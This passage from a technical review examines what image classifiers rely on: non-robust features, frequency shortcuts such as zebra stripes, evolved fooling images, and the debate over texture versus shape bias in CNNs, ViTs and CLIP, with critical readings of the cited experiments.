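This conclusion depends on what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues required only that a feature predict the label, so a feature can meet their definition even if it doesn't help a network learn to fill in patches. The newer result is still evidence against the idea that any capable learner will find the same hidden clues. It does not show that training without labels makes a network hard to fool, because ordinary networks trained by contrastive learning were also easy to fool in the same tests.

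Li and colleagues also challenge a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on pictures with mainly robust features produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues' own version of that network labelled only 3.5 per cent of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4 in 255, and only 0.2 per cent when they used contrastive learning. Choosing the right features for the training set is apparently not enough to make a network robust.

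### Why hidden clues need not be fine detail

The definition of a non-robust feature depends on the size of a change, not its spatial frequency. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a model label a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may tint the whole picture slightly blue. An even tint has a spatial frequency of zero, but people still cannot see it if it is faint enough.

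A formula for linear features makes the relation clearer. Let a feature add up the pixels with weights whose squares sum to 1, and let s be how much that sum typically varies from picture to picture. After dividing by s to put all features on one scale, an attacker with a total budget of ε can shift the feature by ε/s. What remains of its usefulness is

E[y · f(x)] − ε/s

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) tested features of truck and frog images from CIFAR-10. Photographs vary little at high frequencies, so an attacker's shift there is large relative to that variation. Single high-frequency features were less robust than low-frequency ones, but also less useful. No single feature stood out as both useful and non-robust, but he could build one by combining many weak features.

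A coarse feature can fail in the same way if it is only slightly useful. Suppose a blue tint has s = 5 and an average agreement with the label of 0.05. A budget of 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues used, can shift that agreement by 0.5/5 = 0.1, enough to make it negative. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes a change of about 4 levels in every blue value.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets the definition, even though its fragile part doesn't predict the label. He notes that the fixed-target experiment still rules out such mixtures as the explanation, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part.

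Programs that detect AI-generated pictures are a more recent example of models relying on coarse clues. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested detectors built on large pretrained encoders by combining the low frequencies of a real photograph with the high frequencies of a regenerated copy, and vice versa. The detectors' verdicts mainly followed the low frequencies.

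People can sometimes see what a network uses. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly much more often than expected by chance.

### Large pretrained models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the relabelling experiment on a large pretrained model. In related work, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training can make CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, better at judging which pictures look alike. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the training suppresses non-robust features.

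*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined which frequencies pretrained models depend on. CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled images, tended to depend on low frequencies. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was the exception.

Even so, fine detail seems to make many models' judgements differ more from people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) blurred test pictures before giving them to a range of models. Mild blurring usually made the models' mistakes coincide more with people's, particularly for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Stronger blurring reduced the agreement again.

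Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, tested how little visible content an encoder needs to match a picture to a class. They started with a white picture and made random changes to single colour values, keeping each change that brought the encoder's output closer to a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts per class, they had altered about 0.3 per cent of the values for OpenCLIP and 0.6 per cent for DINOv3. The pictures looked like blank sheets with a few coloured dots, but OpenCLIP matched 94.1 per cent of them to the chosen class ahead of 999 others, and DINOv3 matched 85.8 per cent.

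Random dots did not have this effect, and the pictures transferred poorly between the two encoders. This poor transfer makes the pictures more like Nakkiran's perturbations than those of Ilyas and colleagues. Their effect probably depends more on peculiarities of one encoder than on clues common in photographs.

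## Striped cloth classified as a zebra

A network can rely too heavily on a zebra's stripes, which are easy to see, unlike the hidden clues in a perturbed image. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. It labelled a horse "ox" and gave "zebra" a low score. When the researchers blended the two pictures, the zebra score rose. They concluded that the network relied mainly on the stripes and made almost no use of the animal's shape.

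The test supports this conclusion only weakly. The network could choose from only ten classes, including zebra, ox, Siamese cat and container ship but not horse, person or clothing, so any label it gave the cloth would have been wrong. "Zebra" is arguably the best of the ten. The blended picture is also hard to interpret. If it scored higher as a zebra than the horse alone, the stripes made the difference. If it also scored higher than the cloth alone, the horse's outline must have helped, which would count against the idea that the network did not use shape. The measurements on whole classes are better evidence.

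### Finding the frequencies behind a label

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to assign a class without using the object's shape. To look for one, Wang and colleagues removed a single frequency from all the test pictures of a class and measured how much the network's loss increased. The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They repeated this for every frequency and ranked the frequencies by the increase in loss.

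The class's dominant frequency map is a mask that keeps the frequencies at the top of this ranking and sets the others to zero. The main tests kept the top 5 per cent, about 2,500 of the 50,176 frequencies in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Further tests kept 1 and 10 per cent.

The researchers then applied the zebra map to every test picture, whether it showed a zebra or not, and calculated two rates:

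true-positive rate = zebras labelled "zebra" / all zebras

false-positive rate = other pictures labelled "zebra" / all other pictures

Wang and colleagues inferred a shortcut when the true-positive and false-positive rates were both high. A high true-positive rate means that these frequencies are enough for the network to recognise zebras, and a high false-positive rate means that it also classifies the same frequencies from a picture of a ship or a dog as a zebra.

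High rates can also occur if the network has a default label for unfamiliar pictures. It may have one for pictures that have lost 95 per cent of their frequencies, since they look unlike any training picture. If it labelled half of all filtered pictures "zebra" regardless of their content, both rates would be 50 per cent. The gap between the two rates therefore matters as much as their size.

### Results by class and network

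The table shows four of the ten classes, with 5 per cent of the frequencies kept. Each cell lists the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, both in per cent. AugMix trains a network on blends of several altered copies of each picture. Style-randomised training replaces the textures in the training pictures but keeps the shapes.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
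|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 | 8 / 0 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| ResNet-18, style-randomised | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 | 46 / 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 | 42 / 4 | 54 / 22 |
| VGG16 | 6 / 5 | 70 / 42 | 66 / 4 | 18 / 1 |

With ordinary training, ResNet-18 still recognised 40 of the 50 zebras, but it also labelled 53 of the 450 other pictures "zebra". It recognised just as many Siamese cats from their own frequency map and rarely mistook other pictures for them, so those frequencies seem to carry real evidence of a cat. The larger ResNet-50 did not avoid the problem. It depended much less on a few zebra frequencies, but it had apparent shortcuts for container ships and airliners.

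Zebras stand out because their pictures contain unusually strong fine detail. To show this, Wang and colleagues calculated the average strength E of each frequency (u, v) in each class and compared class c with the nine others:

D_c(u, v) = Σⱼ sign(E_c(u, v) − Eⱼ(u, v))

The result is 9 if class c is stronger at that frequency than every other class and −9 if it is weaker than all the others. Zebras scored high across the middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds scored low at almost all frequencies. The networks learned to distinguish these two classes sooner than the others, but ResNet-18 had a clear shortcut only for zebras, so an unusual spectrum does not always produce one.

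An experiment with artificial pictures supports the idea that networks first learn whatever separates the classes most easily. The researchers built four sets of pictures, each with one class confined to a single band of frequencies. The networks learned that class first in all four sets, even when its band was the highest. Whether networks learn coarse detail first, as they did in the CIFAR-10 experiments, may therefore depend on which frequencies best separate the classes.

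### Removing one shortcut and gaining another

Style-randomised training cut the true-positive rate for zebras from 80 to 6 per cent and for container ships from 54 to 6 per cent. Accuracy on unfiltered pictures hardly changed, falling from 92.0 to 91.6 per cent. If texture no longer predicts the class of a training picture, the network has to use other features to classify it.

The network seems to have found a coarse pattern for Siamese cats. The map for this class consists mostly of low frequencies, which preserve the animal's rough outline. The network recognised 98 per cent of the cats from these frequencies but also labelled 55 per cent of the other pictures "Siamese cat". Wang and colleagues call this a shape-based shortcut, but with so many false positives, the label may partly be the network's default for blurred pictures.

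How much of the zebra shortcut disappeared depends on the cut-off. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the frequencies, the style-trained network recognised 66 per cent of the zebras, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The ordinary network recognised 90 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 12 per cent. The style-trained network could evidently recognise many zebras from a limited set of frequencies, but it needed more frequencies than the ordinary network did.

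The researchers also trained a ViT on the ten classes and tested it on pictures filtered with the style-trained network's maps. It recognised 82 per cent of the Siamese cats and 92 per cent of the container ships, with false-positive rates of 22 and 25 per cent. The researchers interpret this as evidence that shortcuts transfer between network designs, which is plausible for the cats. But the style-trained network had recognised only 6 per cent of the ships from the same frequencies, so it had no ship shortcut to transfer, and the ViT was better at recognising ships from what remained in the filtered pictures.

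Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of related objects. They used horses in place of zebras and counted "zebra" as the correct answer. The ordinary ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 3 per cent of the horses, compared with an average of 37 per cent correct over all ten classes. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the network's reliance on stripes, but the style-trained network, which had lost most of its zebra shortcut, labelled none of the horses "zebra". "Ox" is also a reasonable answer for a horse when "horse" is not an option, so the test gives little evidence about whether a shortcut caused the error.

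### Frequencies that act together

Ranking frequencies by removing them one at a time can miss those that matter jointly. Suppose a zebra's stripes produce two strong waves of slightly different frequency, and the network can recognize the zebra from either one. Removing just one barely raises the loss, so both waves rank low, even though the network would fail if both were removed.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested whole sets of frequencies. Their search divides the spectrum into large square blocks. It repeatedly picks 60 per cent of the blocks at random, removes all other frequencies from a sample of training pictures, and measures the loss for each class. In the next stage, it divides the sets with the lowest loss into smaller blocks and again keeps 60 per cent. After six stages, about 5 per cent of the spectrum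 is left (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

The search measures all classes at once, which makes it practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network, it tried 5,500 sets and took about nine days on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the one-at-a-time method would have taken 354 days.

The ten-class ResNet-18 recognised 90 per cent of the oxen from the set of frequencies found by the new random search, compared with 2 per cent from the old method's set. For airliners, the figures were 88 and 8 per cent. For zebras, the old method did better, with 80 per cent compared with 70 for the random search.

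The researchers then examined four networks trained on ImageNet: two ResNets, a ViT, and CCT (a transformer that starts with convolutional layers). The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes had a true-positive rate above each threshold when only about 5 per cent of the frequencies were left.

| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 70% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
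| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Both CNNs and transformers could therefore recognise some pictures in many classes from a few frequencies, but only a small number of classes had strong shortcuts. The search may have missed other shortcuts because it tried only a limited number of frequency sets.

The most extreme case was "window screen", the fine mesh that keeps out insects. ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of the complete pictures and 94 per cent of the filtered ones. Removing the rest of the scene may have helped by leaving only the mesh. Alternatively, keeping only a few frequencies can make any picture look like a grating, and the network might label all such pictures "window screen". A false-positive rate would help distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues defined shortcuts by true positives alone. Their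 definition also counts the ordinary ResNet-18's result for Siamese cats as a strong shortcut, despite a 4 per cent false-positive rate in the earlier test.

### Why networks with shortcuts can still score well

Researchers often test networks on out-of-distribution pictures, which differ systematically from the training pictures. If the differences leave textures largely intact, a network that depends on texture can still do well. Wang and colleagues compared classes that have shortcuts with classes that don't on several such test sets.

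The shortcut classes had higher accuracy than the other classes on ordinary ImageNet pictures, newly collected photographs and the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C. They also had higher accuracy under FGSM attacks, presumably because a change of at most 4 brightness levels hardly alters a strong texture. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and toys, which often replace the natural texture. The two groups had similar accuracy on black-and-white sketches.

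A class that a network can recognise from 5 per cent of the frequencies is probably easy in other respects too, which may be why the network also recognises it better under noise and blur. The better scores therefore do not prove that shortcuts make a network robust. However, this explanation does not account for why the easier classes became the harder ones on cartoons and paintings. That reversal is good evidence that the network relies on texture to recognise those classes.

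A network can also have many shortcuts and still use other information. CCT and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, at 80.6 and 80.1 per cent. On damaged photographs, CCT reached 57.7 per cent and ResNet-50 reached 48.9, although CCT had shortcuts for far more classes. CCT also recognised its strongest shortcut classes more easily from complete pictures than from filtered ones, which suggests that it used more than the dominant frequencies.

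### Evolved patterns with confident labels

Years before researchers looked for frequency shortcuts, they had found that models could confidently label pictures that contained no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to match the classes of AlexNet, an early CNN trained on ImageNet. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeatedly changed one of these pictures at random, and if the result scored higher for any class, it replaced that class's picture.

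In one version, the program changed pixels independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, it changed a small formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. Formulas with sine waves and similar functions tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. The recognition model's median confidence across the classes was 88 per cent for the regular patterns after 5,000 rounds, compared with 22 per cent for the static after 20,000.

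Many patterns contained a recognisable feature of their class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the evolutionary program only has to produce features that distinguish a class from others, not everything a typical example contains. The program had less success with dogs and cats. ImageNet has so many similar breeds that a pattern which raises the score for one also raises it for others, although these classes may also have been harder to imitate because they had more training pictures.

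The researchers also tested whether repetition affected the network's confidence. They removed some copies of the repeated element by hand and measured the confidence again. In many pictures it fell slightly, so the extra copies had made the network more confident, even where a real object would never have so many parts. They took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure.

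A large change in the evidence may lower a network's confidence only slightly, because the network converts its internal scores into probabilities, which change little near 100 per cent. Halving one label's lead in score over a single rival can lower its confidence from 99.99 to 99 per cent. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much the repeated parts contributed.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolution experiment on AlexNet and two later networks. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, with about as many attempts per class as in the original study.

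| Network | Regular patterns | Independent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original study | 88.1 | 21.6 |
| AlexNet, repeated | 90.8 | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 28.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 95.1 |

ResNet-50 was harder to fool, but with more attempts its median confidence rose to about 80 per cent for both kinds of picture. The ViT was most confident about static. Models can therefore make confident errors on pictures that have neither an object nor a regular pattern, so the evolved stripes are weaker evidence that models rely on texture than they seemed in 2014. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the test of removing repeated elements.

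Training reduced the problem much more in one study than in the other. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network with the evolved patterns as an extra class, its median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88 to 12 per cent. Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of each network, and median confidence on regular patterns was still 60 per cent or more. This left the networks' features unchanged, which may be why it helped so little.

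Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, extended the idea to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They computed one unrecognisable picture for 25 ImageNet labels at once, and it matched those labels better than 99.9 per cent of the real photographs of the 25 classes did. Similar pictures also worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same kind.

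A single picture is unlikely to contain a convincing cue for 25 different things. Freiberger and colleagues offer another explanation. CLIP represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, and the picture lists stay apart from the caption lists even when a picture matches its caption. A real photograph and its caption typically score about 0.3 out of 1, which leaves room for an artificial picture to score higher. When the researchers moved the two kinds of list closer together, the artificial picture outscored only 3 per cent of the photographs. A new picture designed for the adjusted model still outscored 63 per cent, so the gap probably explains part of the weakness. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results may not apply to the encoders of current vision-language models.

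### When stripes are good evidence

Nearly every photograph of a zebra shows black and white stripes, and few other photographs do, so a network that ignored them would be throwing away good evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on where the pictures come from. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a zebra given stripes = (share of zebras with stripes / share of other pictures with stripes) × odds of a zebra beforehand

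Suppose a tenth of the pictures show zebras, as in a test with ten equal classes, and that 99 per cent of the zebra pictures and 1 per cent of the others contain such stripes. The odds that a striped picture shows a zebra are then 99 × 1/9 = 11 to 1, or about 92 per cent. Now suppose a clothes shop uses the network on its catalogue, where one picture in 10,000 shows a zebra and 2 per cent of the others show zebra print. Only about 0.5 per cent of the striped pictures in the catalogue show a zebra.

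By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, stripes are a useful feature in the training pictures because they correlate with the label on average. The same stripes become a shortcut when the same network relies on that correlation in pictures where it no longer holds and fails to use other evidence that could correct the answer, such as a sleeve or a human face.

The tests with dominant frequency maps show that a few frequencies can be enough to produce a label, but not that they would override contrary evidence in a complete picture. A fairer version of the cloth test would use a network also trained to recognise people and clothes. If it still labelled the cloth a zebra with high confidence, the stripes would be overriding evidence that the network had learned to recognise.

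Cues other than texture can also mislead networks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examined tasks in which fine patterns define the classes, such as identifying fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue under a microscope. The networks depended mostly on a few low frequencies, which the paper attributes to background features such as shading and camera effects. It calls this a shortcut because removing those frequencies from both the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks. Removing the same frequencies improved accuracy on foggy pictures by up to 40 per cent.

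This criterion is stricter than recognition from a few frequencies because it requires evidence that the cue does harm. Such evidence is still not conclusive, since removing the lowest frequencies also evens out the lighting, which could itself make training easier. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are ordinary objects, the same treatment raised accuracy by only 0.6 per cent.

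## Cat-shaped images with elephant skin

Zebra-print clothing combines the texture of one thing with the shape of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) deliberately created images with this kind of mismatch for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*. Their best-known picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People still call it a cat, but a ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

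### How the researchers made and scored the images

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, elephant, bear and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They used only pictures that four ImageNet CNNs labelled correctly, so the networks could recognise every shape and texture before the researchers combined them.

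Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, like a patch of fur. Many man-made objects, such as bottles, have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many of them side by side. These pictures count as textures under the definition, although each object in them has its own shape.

The researchers then combined objects with textures using a method called style transfer. It adjusts the pixels of a picture until the picture's feature maps in a CNN resemble those of the object photograph and the correlations between the maps resemble those of the texture picture. The correlations record which features occur together but not where, so they capture the texture without its layout. The researchers made five of the resulting images, called cue-conflict images, for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category.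 They excluded 80 of the 1,280 images from the analysis because their shape and texture categories were the same.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gives 20 of 100 images the shape's label, 60 the texture's label and 20 some other label, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 per cent. The score excludes the last 20 images, which matters because many of the blended images were hard to recognise, and both people and networks often gave a label that matched neither cue.

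People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar bias to one trained on ImageNet.

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues gave those results less weight because the networks had never trained on images like these. The researchers considered cue-conflict images a fairer test because they look more like ordinary photographs.

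### Training on painted textures

To find out whether the training pictures caused the bias, the researchers built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every picture has the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A dog keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brush strokes that could also cover a car, so texture no longer predicts the label.

A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training. Both networks had the same design, so the design does not force a ResNet-50 to rely on texture.

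The change lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both sets together, then again on ordinary photographs, raised it to 76.7 per cent. Using this last network in a program that draws boxes around objects raised the program's score from 70.7 to 75.1.

On the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, training on both ordinary and painted pictures reduced the average error score from 76.7, the score for ordinary training, to 69.3. Training on painted pictures alone gave a slightly worse score of 77.3, despite the much higher shape bias. A stronger shape bias therefore did not by itself make the network more robust on average.

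Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also traced the bias mainly to training. They found that data augmentation, such as blurring the training pictures, raised shape bias more than changing the architecture did, according to a summary by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

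### Recognising objects from small patches

A network trained on ordinary photographs may be able to recognize objects with little information about their overall shape. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed this with BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that collects evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. BagNet can detect an eye and a piece of fur, but it cannot detect that the eye is above the mouth unless both fit in one patch.

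BagNet ranked the correct label in its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, it did as well as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues, who measured a slightly lower score for the 33-pixel version, also trained BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each network ranked the correct label in its top five. Each network was tested on the kind of picture it had trained on.

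| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not restricted | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches are enough to recognise most ordinary photographs, but far fewer painted images. This is evidence about what the ImageNet task requires, but it doesn't show how an ordinary CNN works. However, Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets made similar errors to VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 and were sensitive to similar features, which suggests that those three networks also depend largely on local detail.

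Local detail need not be texture, however. A patch 33 pixels wide has room for an eye or a small wheel, which are shapes.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the textures in cue-conflict images also carry other cues. A boat filled with "chair texture" contains the colours of chairs and pieces of their outlines, so a network that labels it "chair" may be responding to small chair shapes.

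They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background. In an image of an airplane with clock texture, clocks cover the sky as well as the plane. A CNN combines evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage just because it fills more of the picture.

Their remaining objection concerns the people. The icons they clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

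In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with texture and left the background white. People still mostly followed shape, but the CNNs had a weaker texture bias than in the main test. The texture in the background may therefore have exaggerated the main result. Style transfer may also have exaggerated it, since it builds the texture from a CNN's own features. The control removed both the background texture and the style transfer, so it can't separate their effects.

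The effect of the icons is harder to judge. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but showed participants no cue-conflict images.

Even a perfect cue-conflict image would show only which cue the network follows when shape and texture disagree, not whether it needs that cue to recognize an object. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives the label "cat" 4 points for texture and 3 for shape, and 2 points are enough to beat all other labels. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 4 points for texture and "cat" gets 3 for shape, so the network always follows texture and has a shape bias of zero. But removing the texture from an ordinary cat photograph still leaves 3 points for shape, which is enough for the right answer, so the network doesn't rely on texture to recognize the cat.

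### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy falls when one cue is weakened and no other cue contradicts it. They picked 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
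- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
- **Colour:** they made the picture grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of every picture for a fifth of a second, then chose a category name or a button marked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

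| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (ViT encoder) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

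The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28 per cent when the images were cut into small pieces. Modern training, which runs longer and uses stronger augmentation, more than doubled the 28 per cent figure without changing the architecture. CLIP came closest to people in all four conditions.

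The texture filter lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than the coarse shuffle did, so the figures don't show that the model relied more on global shape than on texture.

### How well the alterations isolate a cue

The texture filter is mild. By the researchers' measurements, it left 49 per cent of the energy at high frequencies and 55 per cent of the local variation in brightness. Some of that is edges, which the filter is designed to preserve, but a good deal of texture can survive too. The 6 by 6 shuffle was much harsher, leaving only 18 per cent of the shape information by their measure. The 80 and 28 per cent figures therefore come from a mild change to one cue and a severe change to another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it.

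The choice of pictures also favoured the ResNet-50. The researchers mostly used the photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, which makes them easier to classify when any one cue is missing.

Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers suppressed texture and 24 per cent when they disrupted local shape. The loss from the texture filter was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs. The harder task may explain part of the difference, since a network has to tell similar dog breeds apart. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, stone walls and spiders' webs, which depended unusually little on local shape.

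Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only these borders onto unshuffled pictures. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 81 per cent with the borders alone and 55 per cent after a real shuffle. With an 8 by 8 grid, the scores were 54 and 7 per cent. The borders alone therefore lowered the scores considerably, but they can't explain the whole loss. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91 per cent with the borders of the 8 by 8 grid, so not all CNNs share this weakness.

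A severe loss of accuracy after shuffling does not prove that a network uses shape. The 6 by 6 shuffle cuts an image into pieces 37 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel window fits inside a piece at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, or about 2 per cent of all positions. The shuffle would cut through nearly every patch that a BagNet-33 uses, even if those patches contained only fur. About 61 per cent of 9-pixel windows would stay intact. The test is therefore better at ruling out reliance on very fine texture than at separating coarse texture from local shape.

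The scoring rule has a smaller effect. A network's answer counted only if the category's total probability was above 50 per cent. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50's result for local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent.

### A stronger texture filter and a different shuffle

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues also altered one cue at a time in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), but reached nearly the opposite result for older CNNs. They removed texture by repeatedly spreading colours along the edges in a picture but barely across them, which leaves smooth areas with clear outlines. They disrupted shape by dividing the picture into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a random piece of the same picture.

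The table gives accuracy in per cent on pictures from 16 classes, followed by each network's shape bias on cue-conflict images.

| Network | Originals | Texture removed | Shape disrupted | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.3 | 22.8 | 77.4 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.9 | 32.6 | 84.8 | 18.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.4 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 45.5 |
| EVA02-L (a larger ViT) | 99.7 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 54.2 |
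| CLIP, ResNet-101 encoder | 96.7 | 60.5 | 77.6 | 24.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 encoder | 97.2 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 56.4 |

The ResNet-101 lost two thirds of its accuracy without texture and only a seventh without shape. The stronger filter probably accounts for much of the loss without texture, but the smooth pictures are also unlike anything in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues were cautious about silhouettes for the same reason.

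The difference in the shuffling results is more puzzling because the cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the 37 pixels of Burgert's pieces. The irregular cells have no regular grid of borders, and because the pieces come from random places, an important part of the object can appear more than once. Heinert and colleagues also tried other ways to cut up the picture. Averaged over their networks, accuracy was 85 per cent for irregular cells, 69 per cent for an 8 by 8 grid of squares and 34 per cent for diamonds about the same size as the squares. A result from one kind of shuffle is therefore weak evidence about shape in general.

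Across 43 networks, the team's combined measure of shape bias gave much the same ranking as the cue-conflict test, with a rank correlation of 0.905 (1 would be identical order). The researchers compared several shuffling methods partly by how well each reproduced the cue-conflict ranking, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy on the pictures without texture, which involves no shuffling, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.925. Networks that follow shape when it conflicts with texture therefore also tend to be better at recognising pictures without texture, though the two abilities are different in principle.

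### What survives from both sides

Older CNNs depend much more on local detail than people do. They classify cue-conflict images by their small-scale content, and their accuracy holds up far better when an image is cut into large rearranged pieces than into small ones. BagNets show that local detail is enough to classify most of ImageNet. Whether this detail counts as texture or local shape depends partly on the definition, since a crowd of small bottles is both.

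Burgert and colleagues have good evidence that a ResNet-50 can recognise many objects after a moderate loss of texture. They did not refute the finding that the model follows texture in cue-conflict images, because they measured which features it relies on, not which it prefers. Their claim that CNNs rely mainly on local shape is less well supported, because the results change considerably with the choice of filter and shuffle.

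Training can greatly change which cues a network uses, as Stylized-ImageNet and the modern training recipe show. Architecture may also matter. Both CLIP encoders in the table learned from pictures and captions, but the ViT had more than twice the shape bias of the ResNet. The encoders also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Why texture is not the same as high frequency

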